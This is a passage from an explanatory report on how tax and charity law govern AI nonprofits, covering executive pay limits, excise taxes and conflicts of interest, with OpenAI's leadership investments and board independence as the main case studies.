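The IRS's best reply would be to point to the radio station. AI companies need safety staff to sell their products to cautious customers and to satisfy regulators, so a charity that trains those staff saves them money. If a recruitment agency would charge $80,000 to find each researcher, the 60 graduates would save the three companies $4.8 million a year in recruitment fees alone. A benefit this easy to price is harder to dismiss as incidental. Arguing that the companies are rivals would not help much, because the IRS has also refused charitable status to organisations that serve a whole industry.

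The charity should still qualify. It chooses its students and subjects without regard to any company's needs, a large minority of its graduates work elsewhere, and the companies' gain is a by-product of the public purpose. The answer would change if one company paid for the programme, chose what it taught and had first pick of the graduates, because the programme would then be like the school for a single bank. The doubtful cases lie between these, for example where the three companies pay for half of the places and their staff select the students. A charity in that position would do well to control admissions itself and record why its teaching is useful outside those companies.

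### Taxes on excess benefits

Until 1996 the tax code's only specific penalty for inurement was revoking the charity's exemption, which punished the charity, and anyone it served, for what an insider had taken. Congress then added section 4958, which taxes the insider on the excess benefit. The IRS can impose this tax instead of revocation or in addition to it. In practice the tax is the only penalty unless the excess is so large that the organisation no longer seems to be functioning as a charity.

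Section 4958 taxes excess benefit transactions, in which a "disqualified person" receives more from a public charity than they give in return. It does not apply to private foundations, which have their own rules on self-dealing. The IRS's *Excise Taxes* (2024) applies the term "disqualified person" to anyone who could exercise substantial influence over the charity at any time in the five years before the transaction. Voting board members, chief executives and finance chiefs qualify automatically, as do their close relatives and any company in which disqualified persons hold more than 35% of the votes.

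For everyone else, the IRS judges influence from the facts. Founding the charity, giving it a lot of money, or running a part of it that accounts for a substantial share of its spending all suggest influence. A chief scientist whose training runs use most of an AI laboratory's budget is therefore probably a disqualified person, even without a seat on the board. A researcher who manages nobody and controls no budget probably is not, in which case section 4958 would not limit their pay, although a salary far above a reasonable level could still count as a private benefit.

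Section 4958 also exempts fixed payments under a person's first binding contract with the charity, if that person was not already a disqualified person when signing it. The exception makes sense because an outsider has no influence over the board yet. An AI charity hiring a chief executive from a company therefore has more freedom in the first contract than when renewing it. A bonus set at the board's discretion is not a fixed payment, so it is not exempt.

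Everything the person receives for their work counts towards total pay, including bonuses, severance, deferred pay and the value of low-interest loans. Pay from a subsidiary that the charity controls also counts. If the charity intends a benefit as pay, it must record that intention when it provides the benefit, usually by reporting it on a tax form. If a chief executive uses $50,000 of the charity's computing for a private start-up and nobody reports it, the IRS can treat the whole $50,000 as an excess benefit, even if the executive's total pay including that amount would have been reasonable.

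The recipient owes a tax of 25% of the excess, and a further 200% if they do not correct the transaction in time. To correct it, the recipient must repay the excess in cash with interest, and a promise to pay later does not count. Board members and officers who knowingly approved the transaction owe 10% of the excess, up to $20,000 for each transaction. Keeping silent can count as taking part if the person had a duty to speak. A board member or officer who opposed the transaction does not owe this tax, and one who relied on a lawyer's reasoned written opinion usually does not owe it either.

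A charity can protect itself by following a procedure that makes the IRS presume that the pay is reasonable:

1. A board or committee approves the pay in advance, and none of its members has a conflict of interest. This rules out the executive's relatives and subordinates, and anyone whose own pay the executive approves.
2. The members obtain and rely on suitable data about what comparable organisations pay for comparable work. A charity with annual receipts of less than $1 million needs only three examples from similar communities.
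3. They write down the terms, who was present and voted, the data they used, and what any conflicted member did. They must do this by their next meeting or within 60 days of the final decision, whichever is later.

If the board pays more than its data support, it must also record why. The IRS can overcome the presumption only with enough evidence to discredit the board's data. A charity that skips the procedure has not necessarily overpaid, but it cannot rely on the presumption in a dispute.

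### A worked example

A hypothetical public charity that tests AI models pays its executive director $3.0 million in 2026. The director has run the charity for six years and renewed the contract last year, so the exception for new recruits does not apply. Pay for comparable jobs supports a salary of $1.2 million.

| Item | Calculation | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess benefit | $3.0m − $1.2m | $1,800,000 | The executive director repays the charity, with interest |
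| Initial tax | 25% of $1.8m | $450,000 | The executive director |
| Additional tax without correction | 200% of $1.8m | $3,600,000 | The executive director |
| Tax on approving managers | 10% of $1.8m is $180,000, but the cap applies | $20,000 | The managers who knowingly approved |
| Tax on high pay (section 4960) | 21% of ($3.0m − $1.0m) | $420,000 | The charity |

If the director repays the money after exactly two years and the applicable federal interest rate is 4%, the repayment is $1,946,880. The initial tax brings the total cost to about $2.4 million. The IRS can cancel the 25% tax if the director has corrected the transaction and the overpayment was due to reasonable cause and not wilful neglect.

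A director who refuses to repay owes $4.05 million in tax, more than the whole salary. The 200% rate exists to make repayment the cheaper choice. But the tax goes to the government, so the charity gains nothing if the director still does not repay. The penalty on managers is much weaker. A board that approves a $1.8 million excess risks no larger a penalty than one that approves a $200,000 excess, because 10% of either amount is at or above the cap.

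The tax in the last row of the table, section 4960, applies whether or not the pay is reasonable. Congress enacted it in 2017, and it charges a tax-exempt employer 21% of whatever it pays an employee above $1 million in a year. It covers both private foundations and public charities. If the imaginary charity had paid its director the $1.2 million that the comparisons supported, nobody would owe tax under section 4958, but the charity would owe $42,000 under section 4960. The IRS confirms that owing one of these taxes does not determine whether the other is owed.

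In 2025 Congress kept the rate and the $1 million threshold but extended the tax to many more people. The tax used to apply only to an organisation's five highest-paid employees and to anyone who had been in that group in an earlier year since 2017. For tax years beginning after 31 December 2025, it applies to every employee and to any former employee who worked there in a tax year beginning after 2016. This matters more to AI laboratories than to most charities, because their highly paid staff include researchers as well as executives. A laboratory that pays ten researchers $1.5 million each could previously have owed tax on only five of them, or $525,000, but now owes $1.05 million on all ten.

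### Whether company salaries are a fair comparison

The result of the worked example depends almost entirely on the $1.2 million figure for the value of comparable work. If the board could have shown that comparable work was worth $3.0 million, there would have been no excess. For an AI charity, the figure depends mainly on whether it may compare its pay with that of AI companies.

The regulation allows a charity to use companies' pay as a comparison when setting its own. Reasonable pay is what people would ordinarily receive for "like services by like enterprises (whether taxable or tax-exempt) under like circumstances". Relevant evidence includes written offers from similar institutions competing for the same person. This makes sense because charities and companies hire from the same small group of researchers, and a charity that could consider only other charities' pay might be unable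 to employ anyone capable of testing the companies' models.

Pay at AI nonprofits can vary widely. In 2016, when OpenAI was still only a nonprofit, it paid its research director, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million and another researcher, Ian Goodfellow, more than $800,000 for less than a full year, The New York Times reported in 2018 from OpenAI's tax return. Both had come from Google. Ai2 paid Ali Farhadi, who had led machine learning work at Apple, $2.1 million in 2024, roughly 1.4% of the institute's spending. If all of that pay counted under section 4960, Ai2 would have owed about $231,000 in tax on it.

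The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered about $250 million over four years to Matt Deitke, a young researcher who had previously worked at Ai2. That averages $62.5 million a year, about 30 times what Ai2 paid its chief executive and more than two-fifths of its total spending in 2024. No charity could match such an offer, and a board that used it to set a salary would not be making a fair comparison.

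Pay at AI companies is hard to compare with pay at a charity, partly because much of it comes in shares. Shares may become worthless, and employees often have to stay for years to receive them, so $2 million in shares of a private company is worth less to most people than $2 million in cash. A charity has no shares to offer, so if its board matches the full amount in cash, its offer is worth more to most people than the company's. The jobs may also differ. Running a testing charity with 50 staff is not the same work as running a research division with thousands, even if the same person could do either.

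Another objection is that many people would accept less to work for a charity whose purpose they believe in. Section 4958 does not require a charity to pay them less, because the test is the market value of the work, not the lowest salary the person would take. Posner, however, suggested in his remark about the fundraiser that paying a supplier twice what it would have accepted could amount to a gift. If a board knows its director would happily stay for $1.2 million, it has a poor reason to pay $3.0 million, whatever companies pay.

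Company salaries are fair evidence of reasonable pay where the work is similar and the board adjusts for shares and scale, but they should not be the only evidence. A sensible board would also look at pay in universities and other research charities, and record why it weighted each figure as it did. Because the presumption favours a board that does this, the law leaves AI charities considerable room to pay high salaries, and lack of money probably limits them more than section 4958 does.

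A low salary also doesn't show that a charity's leader gains little from the role, because the leader may profit from investments in companies that do business with the charity. OpenAI's nonprofit reported paying its chief executive, Sam Altman, about $76,000 in 2023. No tax authority would call that excessive, but the figure would not include any such investment gains.

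## Conflicts of interest and the duty of loyalty

The duty of loyalty requires a charity's directors to act for the charity and its purpose, not for themselves or another organisation. Conflicts of interest put that loyalty at risk. While the limits on pay cover what a charity's leaders receive from the charity, the duty of loyalty also covers what they could gain elsewhere from the decisions they make for it.

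Section 5231 of the California Corporations Code, reproduced in Justia's *2009 California Corporations Code* (2009), requires directors to act in good faith and in the way they believe is best for the charity. English trustees must base their decisions only on the charity's best interests, according to the Charity Commission's *Identifying and managing conflicts of interest in a charity* (2026). The Commission rewrote this guidance, known as CC29, in April 2026.

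### Three kinds of conflict

A financial conflict exists when a director, or someone close to the director, could gain money or something else of value from the charity's decision. For example, if a charity that tests AI models is choosing where to rent computers, a director who owns part of a cloud company that wants the contract has a financial conflict. Under CC29, the conflict exists even if the gain is small or the charity would get a good price.

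A duty to another organisation can cause a conflict even when nobody stands to gain money. CC29 gives the example of a trustee of two care home charities that both plan to bid for the same council contract. The trustee cannot act in the best interests of both, and knows things about each that would help the other. Two AI safety charities that share a director would have the same problem if they applied for the same grant. The directors who sit on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls also owe duties to two organisations.

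The third kind is a personal or ideological tie. Shivon Zilis, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2020 to 2023, has four children with Elon Musk, the OpenAI co-founder who started a rival company in 2023. Local News Matters (2026) reported that Zilis voted for a 2023 contract with Microsoft that Musk later called a breach of OpenAI's charitable trust. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company portrayed Zilis as Musk's ally on the board. Zilis replied "Certainly not" when asked whether passing information to Musk had been part of the job, according to California Insider's *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial*. The Microsoft vote suggests that the relationship did not determine all of Zilis's decisions. But directors also see confidential plans, so a tie to a competitor can matter even if it never changes a vote.

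Ideological ties are harder to classify. The Council on Foundations' *Conflicts of Interest and Form 1023* warns grantmakers that political involvements can divide a director's loyalties. However, a charity needs directors who believe in its purpose, and a strong opinion about AI is not a conflict in itself. A director who thinks AI development should slow down can still judge fairly whether an evaluator's test was sound. This is more doubtful if the director also helps lead a campaign that depends on the test having a particular result. In that case, the board can treat the tie much like a duty to another organisation.

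### Having a conflict and acting wrongly on it

A trustee can have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong. In the Charity Commission's *Let’s talk about conflicts of interest in charities* (2026), a case manager describes a trustee whose husband, a decorator, offers to paint the village hall for half the usual price. The trustees may well be right to accept, but she still has a conflict and must declare it, because she has an interest in her husband being paid.

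Trustees act wrongly if they hide a conflict, ignore it or let it affect the decision. According to the Charity Commission's *Unmanaged conflicts of interest increase risk of financial abuse in charities*, most unmanaged conflicts come from a lack of awareness rather than deliberate wrongdoing. Even so, a court may find the decision invalid, and the trustees may have to cover the charity's losses themselves. At the Captain Tom Foundation, named after a British fundraiser, repeated failures to manage conflicts led to personal benefits for those involved, and the trustees responsible were disqualified.

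Nonprofits commonly do business with their own board members. *Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (Francie Ostrower, Urban Institute, 2007), a survey of more than 5,100 American nonprofits, found that 21% had bought or rented goods, services or property from a board member or an associated company in the previous two years. Among nonprofits that spent more than $10 million a year, the figure was over 41%. By their own assessment, most had paid the market price or less. A ban on all such deals would therefore disrupt many ordinary charities, and the law mostly regulates how a board approves these deals.

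### A conflict policy, step by step

The IRS's *Sample Conflict of Interest Policy* (2023) is a model for organisations applying for tax exemption. CC29 addresses similar issues for English trustees. Section 5233 of the California code defines self-dealing as a transaction, made without proper approval, between a charity and one of its directors or a business in which a director has a material financial interest. The table compares how the three treat a financial conflict.

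| Step | Sample policy | CC29 | Section 5233 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The director discloses the interest and all material facts | The trustee declares the conflict before any discussion | The board must know the material facts about the deal and the director's interest |
| Recusal | The director may make a presentation, then leaves for the discussion and vote | The trustee leaves the discussion, takes no part in the decision and does not count towards the quorum | The director's vote does not count, but his or her presence may count towards the quorum |
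| Comparison with alternatives | The board investigates whether it could get a better deal without a conflict | The trustees consider whether to drop the proposal or remove the conflict in another way | The board investigates and finds that it could not reasonably get a better deal, or this is in fact true |
| Vote | A majority of the disinterested directors | Enough unconflicted trustees to form a quorum | A majority of all directors in office, without the interested director's vote |
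| Minutes | Record the interest, the discussion, the alternatives and the votes | Record the conflict, when the trustee declared it and how the board managed it | No separate rule, but the charity needs evidence that it met the other conditions |

Suppose the imaginary testing charity has nine directors, one of whom co-owns a cloud company. The company offers the charity a year of computing for $900,000. The board asks two other suppliers, which quote $1 million and $1.1 million. The director discloses the stake, answers questions about the service and leaves the meeting. The other directors then check that the three offers cover the same machines and support.

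In California, a nine-member board needs five yes votes, and the interested director's vote does not count. If only six directors attend, including the interested one, the other five must all vote yes.

If the director's company instead charged $1.05 million, the deal would be hard to justify but not necessarily unlawful. Nonprofit Law Blog's *California Nonprofit Law* suggests that a board might point to better quality, experience or terms, but would need to be very confident about them if the price difference were large. Disclosure alone would not be enough, because the statute also requires the transaction to be fair and reasonable to the charity.

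### Which parts are law

Section 5233 is binding law, and if a transaction does not meet its conditions, a court can order the interested director to hand over any profit, return property or pay damages. The charity cannot buy insurance to cover a director for breaking this rule. The charity can also get approval from the attorney general or a court before or after the transaction. When it is not practicable to ask the full board in time, a committee can approve the transaction if the board ratifies it at its next meeting.

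The statute does not apply when a board sets a director's pay, which other rules cover. It also does not apply to a transaction that the interested director does not know about, if the amount is no more than $100,000 or 1% of the charity's receipts for the previous year, whichever is less. For a testing charity that takes in $5 million a year, the limit is $50,000.

California treats a duty to another organisation more leniently. Under section 5234 (also reproduced in Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 5234*), a transaction between two organisations that share a director stands if the board knows about the other directorship and approves the deal in good faith without needing that director's vote. Without that approval, the transaction still stands if it is just and reasonable to the charity. The board does not have to look for a better offer. Neither section covers a purely personal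 or ideological tie, so only the general duty of loyalty and the charity's own policy apply to it.

Federal tax law does not require a charity to have a conflict of interest policy, though the IRS encourages charities to adopt the sample policy in its *Form 1023*. Form 990, the annual return, asks whether the organisation has a written policy, whether its leaders must disclose their interests every year, and whether it "regularly and consistently" monitors and enforces the policy. The law firm Miller & Chevalier discussed the third question when the IRS redesigned the form. A charity can answer no to all three questions and keep its exemption.

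These questions still have some effect because the answers are public. Tax law also rewards one part of a good policy, since pay is presumed reasonable only if members without a conflict approve it. The law is much stricter for private foundations, barring many transactions with insiders even on fair terms. Ai2, which filed as a private foundation for 2024, therefore has less freedom to do business with its directors than METR or Transluce would have as public charities.

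CC29 contains both legal requirements and advice. Trustees must act only in the charity's interests, follow the charity's own rules on conflicts and have legal authority before paying a trustee. The advice is that they "should" have a written conflict policy. However, a charitable company whose articles have no rules on conflicts must add them before it makes a decision that involves a conflict.

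### OpenAI's 2019 rule and its start-up fund

OpenAI announced conflict-of-interest rules when it set up a for-profit partnership. According to *OpenAI LP* (2019), only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the nonprofit's mission might conflict, including payouts to investors and employees.

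Unlike most conflict policies, this rule limited how many directors could have a conflict. But it covered only stakes in OpenAI, so a director who owned a third of one of the partnership's suppliers, but no stake in the partnership itself, could vote unless another policy prevented it.

That gap matters because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a director, has no direct equity in it but owns large stakes in other companies. He confirmed in court that he also has an indirect interest in OpenAI through the start-up investor Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

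The OpenAI Startup Fund, which OpenAI launched in 2021 to invest outside partners' money, including Microsoft's, in young AI companies, raised a different problem. OpenAI presented the fund as its own, but Axios reported in February 2024 that Altman legally owned it. OpenAI said that the arrangement was temporary, to let the fund start quickly, and that Altman had no financial interest in the fund. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filing the following month showed that control had passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund.

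If OpenAI's account is right, Altman did not profit from the fund. Even so, legal control over investments has value because whoever holds it can decide which companies get money. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by putting the fund in the name of an entity it controlled.

### Altman's outside investments

The fullest public figures on Altman's holdings come from a document that Musk's lawyer showed in court in May 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies that dealt* (2026) reported that the document listed nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, along with the value of Altman's holdings at the end of 2025. The largest were $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. It also listed the chipmaker Cerebras and Reddit, although Altman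 had sold his Reddit shares by then.

Helion is the most important case. Altman first invested in it in 2015 and owns about a third of it, according to GeekWire. He testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouched for the deal. In 2024 Helion signed an agreement to secure future energy for OpenAI. Altman chaired Helion until March 2026, when he left its board as the two companies explored a larger deal.

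Altman also proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, according to press reports cited by the House Oversight Committee (2026). Helion had no revenue, and private investors had previously valued it at $5.4 billion. At the proposed valuation, Altman's stake would have been worth about $11 billion, before dilution from any new shares.

The interests of OpenAI's charity could have been quite different. If $5.4 billion had still been the right valuation, OpenAI would have received shares worth about $77 million for its $500 million. The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of the company after the recapitalisation, so its share of the $423 million loss would have been about $110 million. Altman, without direct equity in OpenAI, would have borne little of it. Nobody outside the companies can say what Helion was worth, and a fusion company that makes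 technical progress can quickly become more valuable. This uncertainty is why a board needs an independent valuation before approving such a deal.

The Cerebras contract is much larger, but Altman's interest in it is far smaller. Reuters put the contract at $10 billion and Altman's stake at $3.2 million. The advocacy site *OpenAI Report Card* puts the contract at $20 billion and adds that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and one of its directors, Adam D'Angelo, also own shares. If the deal doubled the value of Cerebras, Altman would gain $3.2 million, less than 0.1% of his wealth, which Forbes estimates at $4 billion. CC29 would still treat that as a financial conflict. Under section 5233, lawyers could argue about whether it was material.

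### Other leaders with outside interests

Bret Taylor chairs OpenAI's board and runs Sierra, a company that sells customer service chatbots and uses OpenAI's models. Taylor told Fortune (2024) that Sierra was an OpenAI customer but did not compete directly with it, and that he could recuse himself where the two overlapped. The OpenAI Report Card says that Sierra is now also an OpenAI "Frontier Partner". By contrast, another director, the investor Reid Hoffman, left the board in 2023 to avoid the appearance of a conflict with other AI start-ups.

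David Vélez and Robin Vince, two bank and finance executives who joined the board in 2026, run companies that OpenAI's website features as customers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, warns that this may create conflicts. The concern is reasonable but modest, since many large companies buy from OpenAI and an ordinary customer gains little from most board decisions. It would be more serious if the board were voting on prices or on a safety measure that would interrupt service to the two companies.

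Brockman's stake in OpenAI is worth about $30 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). According to the House committee's letter, he also has stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. These holdings give Brockman a reason to favour some of the same deals as Altman, so he is not a neutral substitute when Altman steps aside.

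### The inquiries and OpenAI's answers

On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about the use of nonprofit money to raise the value of companies in which leaders hold interests. Comer asked for a briefing, all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, and records of an audit committee that OpenAI's new board set up after Altman was fired and rehired in 2023. According to press reports quoted in the letter, the earlier board knew little about Altman's investments and could not tell how he might benefit from OpenAI's deals.

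Four days later, ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to look closely at OpenAI's filings before its planned stock market listing. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reports that they argued state pension funds would be "forced buyers" of the shares through pooled investments. They also argued that Altman's lack of direct equity gave him only a limited interest in OpenAI's success, whereas the 2019 rule had treated the absence of a stake as a protection.

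All ten attorneys general are Republicans, and The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO* notes that Comer had supported Musk's work in government. Their motives do not change the figures from the court document. The more important limitation is that the ten states' letter is about protecting investors. California and Delaware, whose attorneys general oversee OpenAI's charity, did not sign it.

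Altman rejects the accusation of self-dealing. He told the court his conflicts were fully disclosed and he recused himself as appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" for Helion's 2024 agreement and did not sign it. When Musk's lawyer asked what recusal meant in practice, Altman said he had stayed out of the decision to proceed and the final sign-off, GeekWire reported. He added that OpenAI had never bought or received power from Helion and that the agreement only gave it the opportunity to. He knew of a second agreement in March 2026 but not its details.

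Altman helped negotiate OpenAI's $200 million data deal with Reddit in 2024, while he held a large stake in Reddit. He said the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. Other people were in the room, and the board was to approve the final terms. He called this arrangement "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal".

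Taylor testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his outside interests. His testimony does not necessarily contradict the reports about 2023, because Taylor joined the board after Altman's firing. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that Altman had recused himself and left Helion's board so that the companies could explore a partnership.

OpenAI did not immediately answer press questions about either inquiry. In an earlier letter to California's attorney general about its restructuring, OpenAI (2025) said that it was fully complying with its legal obligations and would continue to do so. It has not published the audit committee's findings, according to Wieder's *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts*. The National Law Review reports that the jury at trial found for Altman because Musk had sued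 too late, without deciding whether the underlying claims were true.

Section 5233 also might not apply to these deals. It covers transactions to which the charity itself is a party, so it may not cover a contract signed by a company the charity controls. OpenAI's nonprofit is also a Delaware corporation. California's attorney general takes the view that the state's self-dealing rules apply to out-of-state nonprofits operating there, but OpenAI's 2025 letter left the choice between Californian and Delaware law unresolved. The statute is still a useful standard for judging the deals.

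### Whether disclosure and recusal cure a conflict

The best argument for Altman's position is that a charity should judge a deal by its terms, not by whether everyone involved is free of conflicts. People who know an industry well usually have investments and friends in it. In the computing example, a board that refused to deal with its own director would pay $100,000 more for the same service. If the other directors know about the interest, compare the alternatives and approve fair terms, the charity loses nothing. California and English law both allow this for most conflicts.

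Altman's knowledge could also be useful to OpenAI, which needs enormous amounts of electricity. An early investor in a fusion company may recognise a good opportunity before others do. If he had kept quiet about Helion because he owned part of it, OpenAI might have missed a valuable deal.

The argument depends on the other directors being able to judge the deal independently, and recusal at the end does not guarantee that. Altman said that he suggested Helion to the board and vouched for it. The IRS's sample policy would allow him to make that presentation and then leave. But a chief executive also influences what staff investigate, which suppliers they meet and how urgent the company's need appears. Altman testified that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went on securing energy and computing, so he could hardly stay out of its energy strategy even if he recused himself from the vote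 on Helion.

Employees may also find it difficult to criticise a deal that their chief executive wants. According to reports cited in the House letter, the proposed Helion investment unnerved some OpenAI staff, who avoided an internal chat channel about it because they feared their comments might end up in court. If staff keep their doubts to themselves, even directors with no conflict of interest may vote without good information.

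The Reddit deal is harder to defend as a recusal. Under CC29, a trustee with a financial conflict should leave the discussion as well as the decision. Negotiating for one side while owning a large stake in the other does not meet that standard, even with colleagues present. OpenAI could have let someone else negotiate and asked Altman for background information. Board approval of the final terms may still have been enough to protect OpenAI, and under section 5233 the important questions would be whether the terms were fair and who voted for them.

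Disclosure and recusal work well for an occasional conflict with a clear boundary, such as a director's offer of computing, if the board actually compares the alternatives, but they work badly for a recurring conflict over a central part of someone's job. CC29 tells trustees to consider removing a serious conflict by dropping the deal or having the conflicted person resign.

Altman partly did this when he left Helion's board. He no longer owes Helion a director's loyalty, but he still had a stake worth $1.7 billion at the last published valuation. Selling a third of a private company is difficult, and a forced sale might be unfair to him. If he keeps the shares, OpenAI's board could at least commission its own valuation, have someone who does not report to Altman run the negotiations, and publish how it compared Helion with other suppliers.

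## What makes a director independent

Recusal protects a charity only if the remaining directors can judge the deal on its merits. Boards therefore need independent directors, who have no ties that could compromise their judgement. The law has no single list of such ties, so the same person can be independent under one rule but not another. NRC Health's *Downloadable Takeaway Definition of Independent Director* (2023), a guide for healthcare boards, warns that no one definition fits every nonprofit.

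### Independent of whom

Most definitions of independence deal mainly with a director's ties to management. A board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them, and a director who works for the chief executive cannot do any of this freely.

Funders can have as much influence as managers, especially over a young charity with one large donor. An employee of that donor who joins the board can challenge the management but may find it hard to disagree with the donor. Under the instructions to Form 990, however, a director does not lose independence merely by donating to the charity, whatever the amount. This rule makes some sense because donors usually want the charity to spend their money well.

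Customers and investors have narrower interests. Customers want low prices and uninterrupted service, and investors want the share price to rise. For a charity that tests AI models, the equivalent tie is to the developers of those models.

When a charity controls a company, the charity's directors may also sit on the company's board, where they help make the decisions that the charity is supposed to check. Under all the definitions compared here, a director who sits on both boards can still count as independent.

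### Four definitions and one director

Form 990 has the most detailed definition for charities. According to the IRS's *Form 990 Part VI*, a charity must report how many of its voting directors are independent, using the form's four-part test even if state law or the charity's conflict policy defines independence differently. An independent director cannot be a paid officer or employee of the charity or a related organisation. Nonprofit Accounting Basics' *Independent Voting Members of the Board* (2025) adds that the director cannot have received more than $10,000 from these organisations as a contractor, apart from expenses and reasonable fees for serving on the board.

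The other two parts of the test cover deals that the director or a family member made with the charity or a related organisation, if they are of the kind that charities report on Schedule L, an attachment to the form. These include loans, grants and excess benefit transactions, according to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*. The accounting firm CBM gives the example of a director who sits on the boards of two related charities, one of which employs the director's daughter for $40,000. The director is not independent on either board.

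The form only collects the number of independent directors, so a charity with none can keep its exemption. A charity can also define independence differently in its own policies. Reinhart's *Tax-Exempt Organizations and the Independent Governing Board*, a law firm's guide, notes that a director who once earned a small consulting fee at the market rate might still count as independent.

California's *Corporations Code section 5227* (Public.Law) allows no more than 49% of a charity's directors to be "interested persons", which means at most five on a board of eleven. Interested persons are people the charity has paid for services in the past 12 months and their close relatives. Reasonable fees for serving as a director do not count as payment for this purpose.

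Stock exchange rules on independent directors could soon matter to OpenAI Group. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq both generally require a majority of independent directors, and neither counts a director as independent if they worked for the company in the past three years. Both also limit how much business an independent director's own firm can do with the company, but they measure that business differently.

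Paragraph 15 of the MOU between OpenAI's nonprofit and the California Attorney General (2025) requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. Employees and members of management do not count as independent, and independent directors must also have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The company's own board decides whether a director has such a relationship or interest.

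An imaginary case shows how far these rules differ. A charity controls an AI company with annual revenue of $2 billion. A woman who sits on both boards also runs an insurer with annual revenue of $20 billion and owns 3% of it. The insurer pays the AI company $150 million a year to use its models. Neither the charity nor the AI company pays her.

| Definition | Main ties that count | Who applies it | Is the insurer's head independent? |
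|---|---|---|---|
| Form 990, Part VI | Employment, contractor pay above $10,000, and reportable deals with the charity or a related organisation | The charity, in its annual return | Yes |
| Section 5227 | Pay from the charity for services, or a close relative who receives it | The charity, subject to a court | Yes, in that she is not an "interested person" |
| New York Stock Exchange | Payments above $1 million or 2% of the revenue of the director's firm, whichever is greater | The company's board, within fixed limits | Possibly: $150 million is below the $400 million limit, but the board must also find no material relationship |
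| Nasdaq | Payments above $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater | The company's board, within fixed limits | No: $150 million is above the $100 million limit |
| MOU, paragraph 15 | Employment, management, or any tie that the board thinks could compromise judgement | The company's board | Whatever the board decides |

She passes the Form 990 test because she owns so little of the insurer. Schedule L generally covers a deal with a director's company only if the charity's insiders and their families control more than 35% of the company. If she owned 40%, the insurer's payments would be reportable and she would not be independent. Oddly, a daughter's $40,000 salary can disqualify a director when a contract worth $150 million a year may not.

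The two exchanges disagree because the New York rule compares the payments with the insurer's revenue, while Nasdaq's compares them with the AI company's. Under Nasdaq's rule, a customer's chief executive is more likely to qualify as independent as the AI company grows. If the AI company's revenue rose to $30 billion, the limit would be $1.5 billion, and few customers spend that much.

Neither measure captures how much the insurer depends on the AI company. The $150 million is less than 1% of the insurer's revenue, but if the insurer has rebuilt its claims department around the company's models, withdrawing one for safety reasons could stop it from handling claims. Its chief executive would then have a strong reason to vote against the withdrawal. Paragraph 15 is broad enough to cover this tie, and in that respect is the best definition. Its weakness is that the directors whose independence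 is in doubt help to decide whether they are independent, without fixed limits on what they may overlook.

### Why California's cap does not bind OpenAI's charity

The cap does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it is a Delaware corporation. Section 5003 of California's code, reproduced by Justia, applies the state's nonprofit corporation law mainly to corporations organised under that law. The MOU likewise treats OpenAI's nonprofit as a "foreign" corporation and defines its directors' duties by Delaware law. The law of the state of incorporation normally determines who may sit on a board, and Delaware has no similar cap.

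The cap would make little difference to the Foundation anyway. Sam Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI, and section 5227 would allow five paid directors on a board of the Foundation's current size. California wrote the section to stop paid staff from controlling a charity, and it counts only pay from the charity itself. A charity that controls a large business could therefore fill its board with that business's employees without breaching the wording.

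### OpenAI's two boards

The MOU has four provisions on who sits on OpenAI's boards and how they handle divided duties:

- Paragraph 14 requires at least one current Foundation director, besides the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), to serve only on the Foundation's board within a year of the recapitalisation.
- Paragraph 15 requires the independent majority on the company's board.
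- Paragraph 16 requires conflict of interest policies and three company committees made up entirely of independent directors. They cover audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance.
- Paragraph 21 requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each.

The SSC can halt the release of a model, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was at first the only Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, founder and chief executive of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the financial company BNY, had joined both boards, which increased the overlap. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked the appointments to a possible stock market debut in 2027. Both men have long experience in finance, which is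 useful to a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He joined the SSC and attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. Christiano is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. To manage the conflict between these roles, he is to recuse himself at the center from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The burden of the recusal therefore falls largely on the government, which loses his help with the work he knows best.

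| Date | Foundation directors | Also on the company's board | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 9 | 8 | 89% |
| June 2026 | 8 | 7 | 88% |
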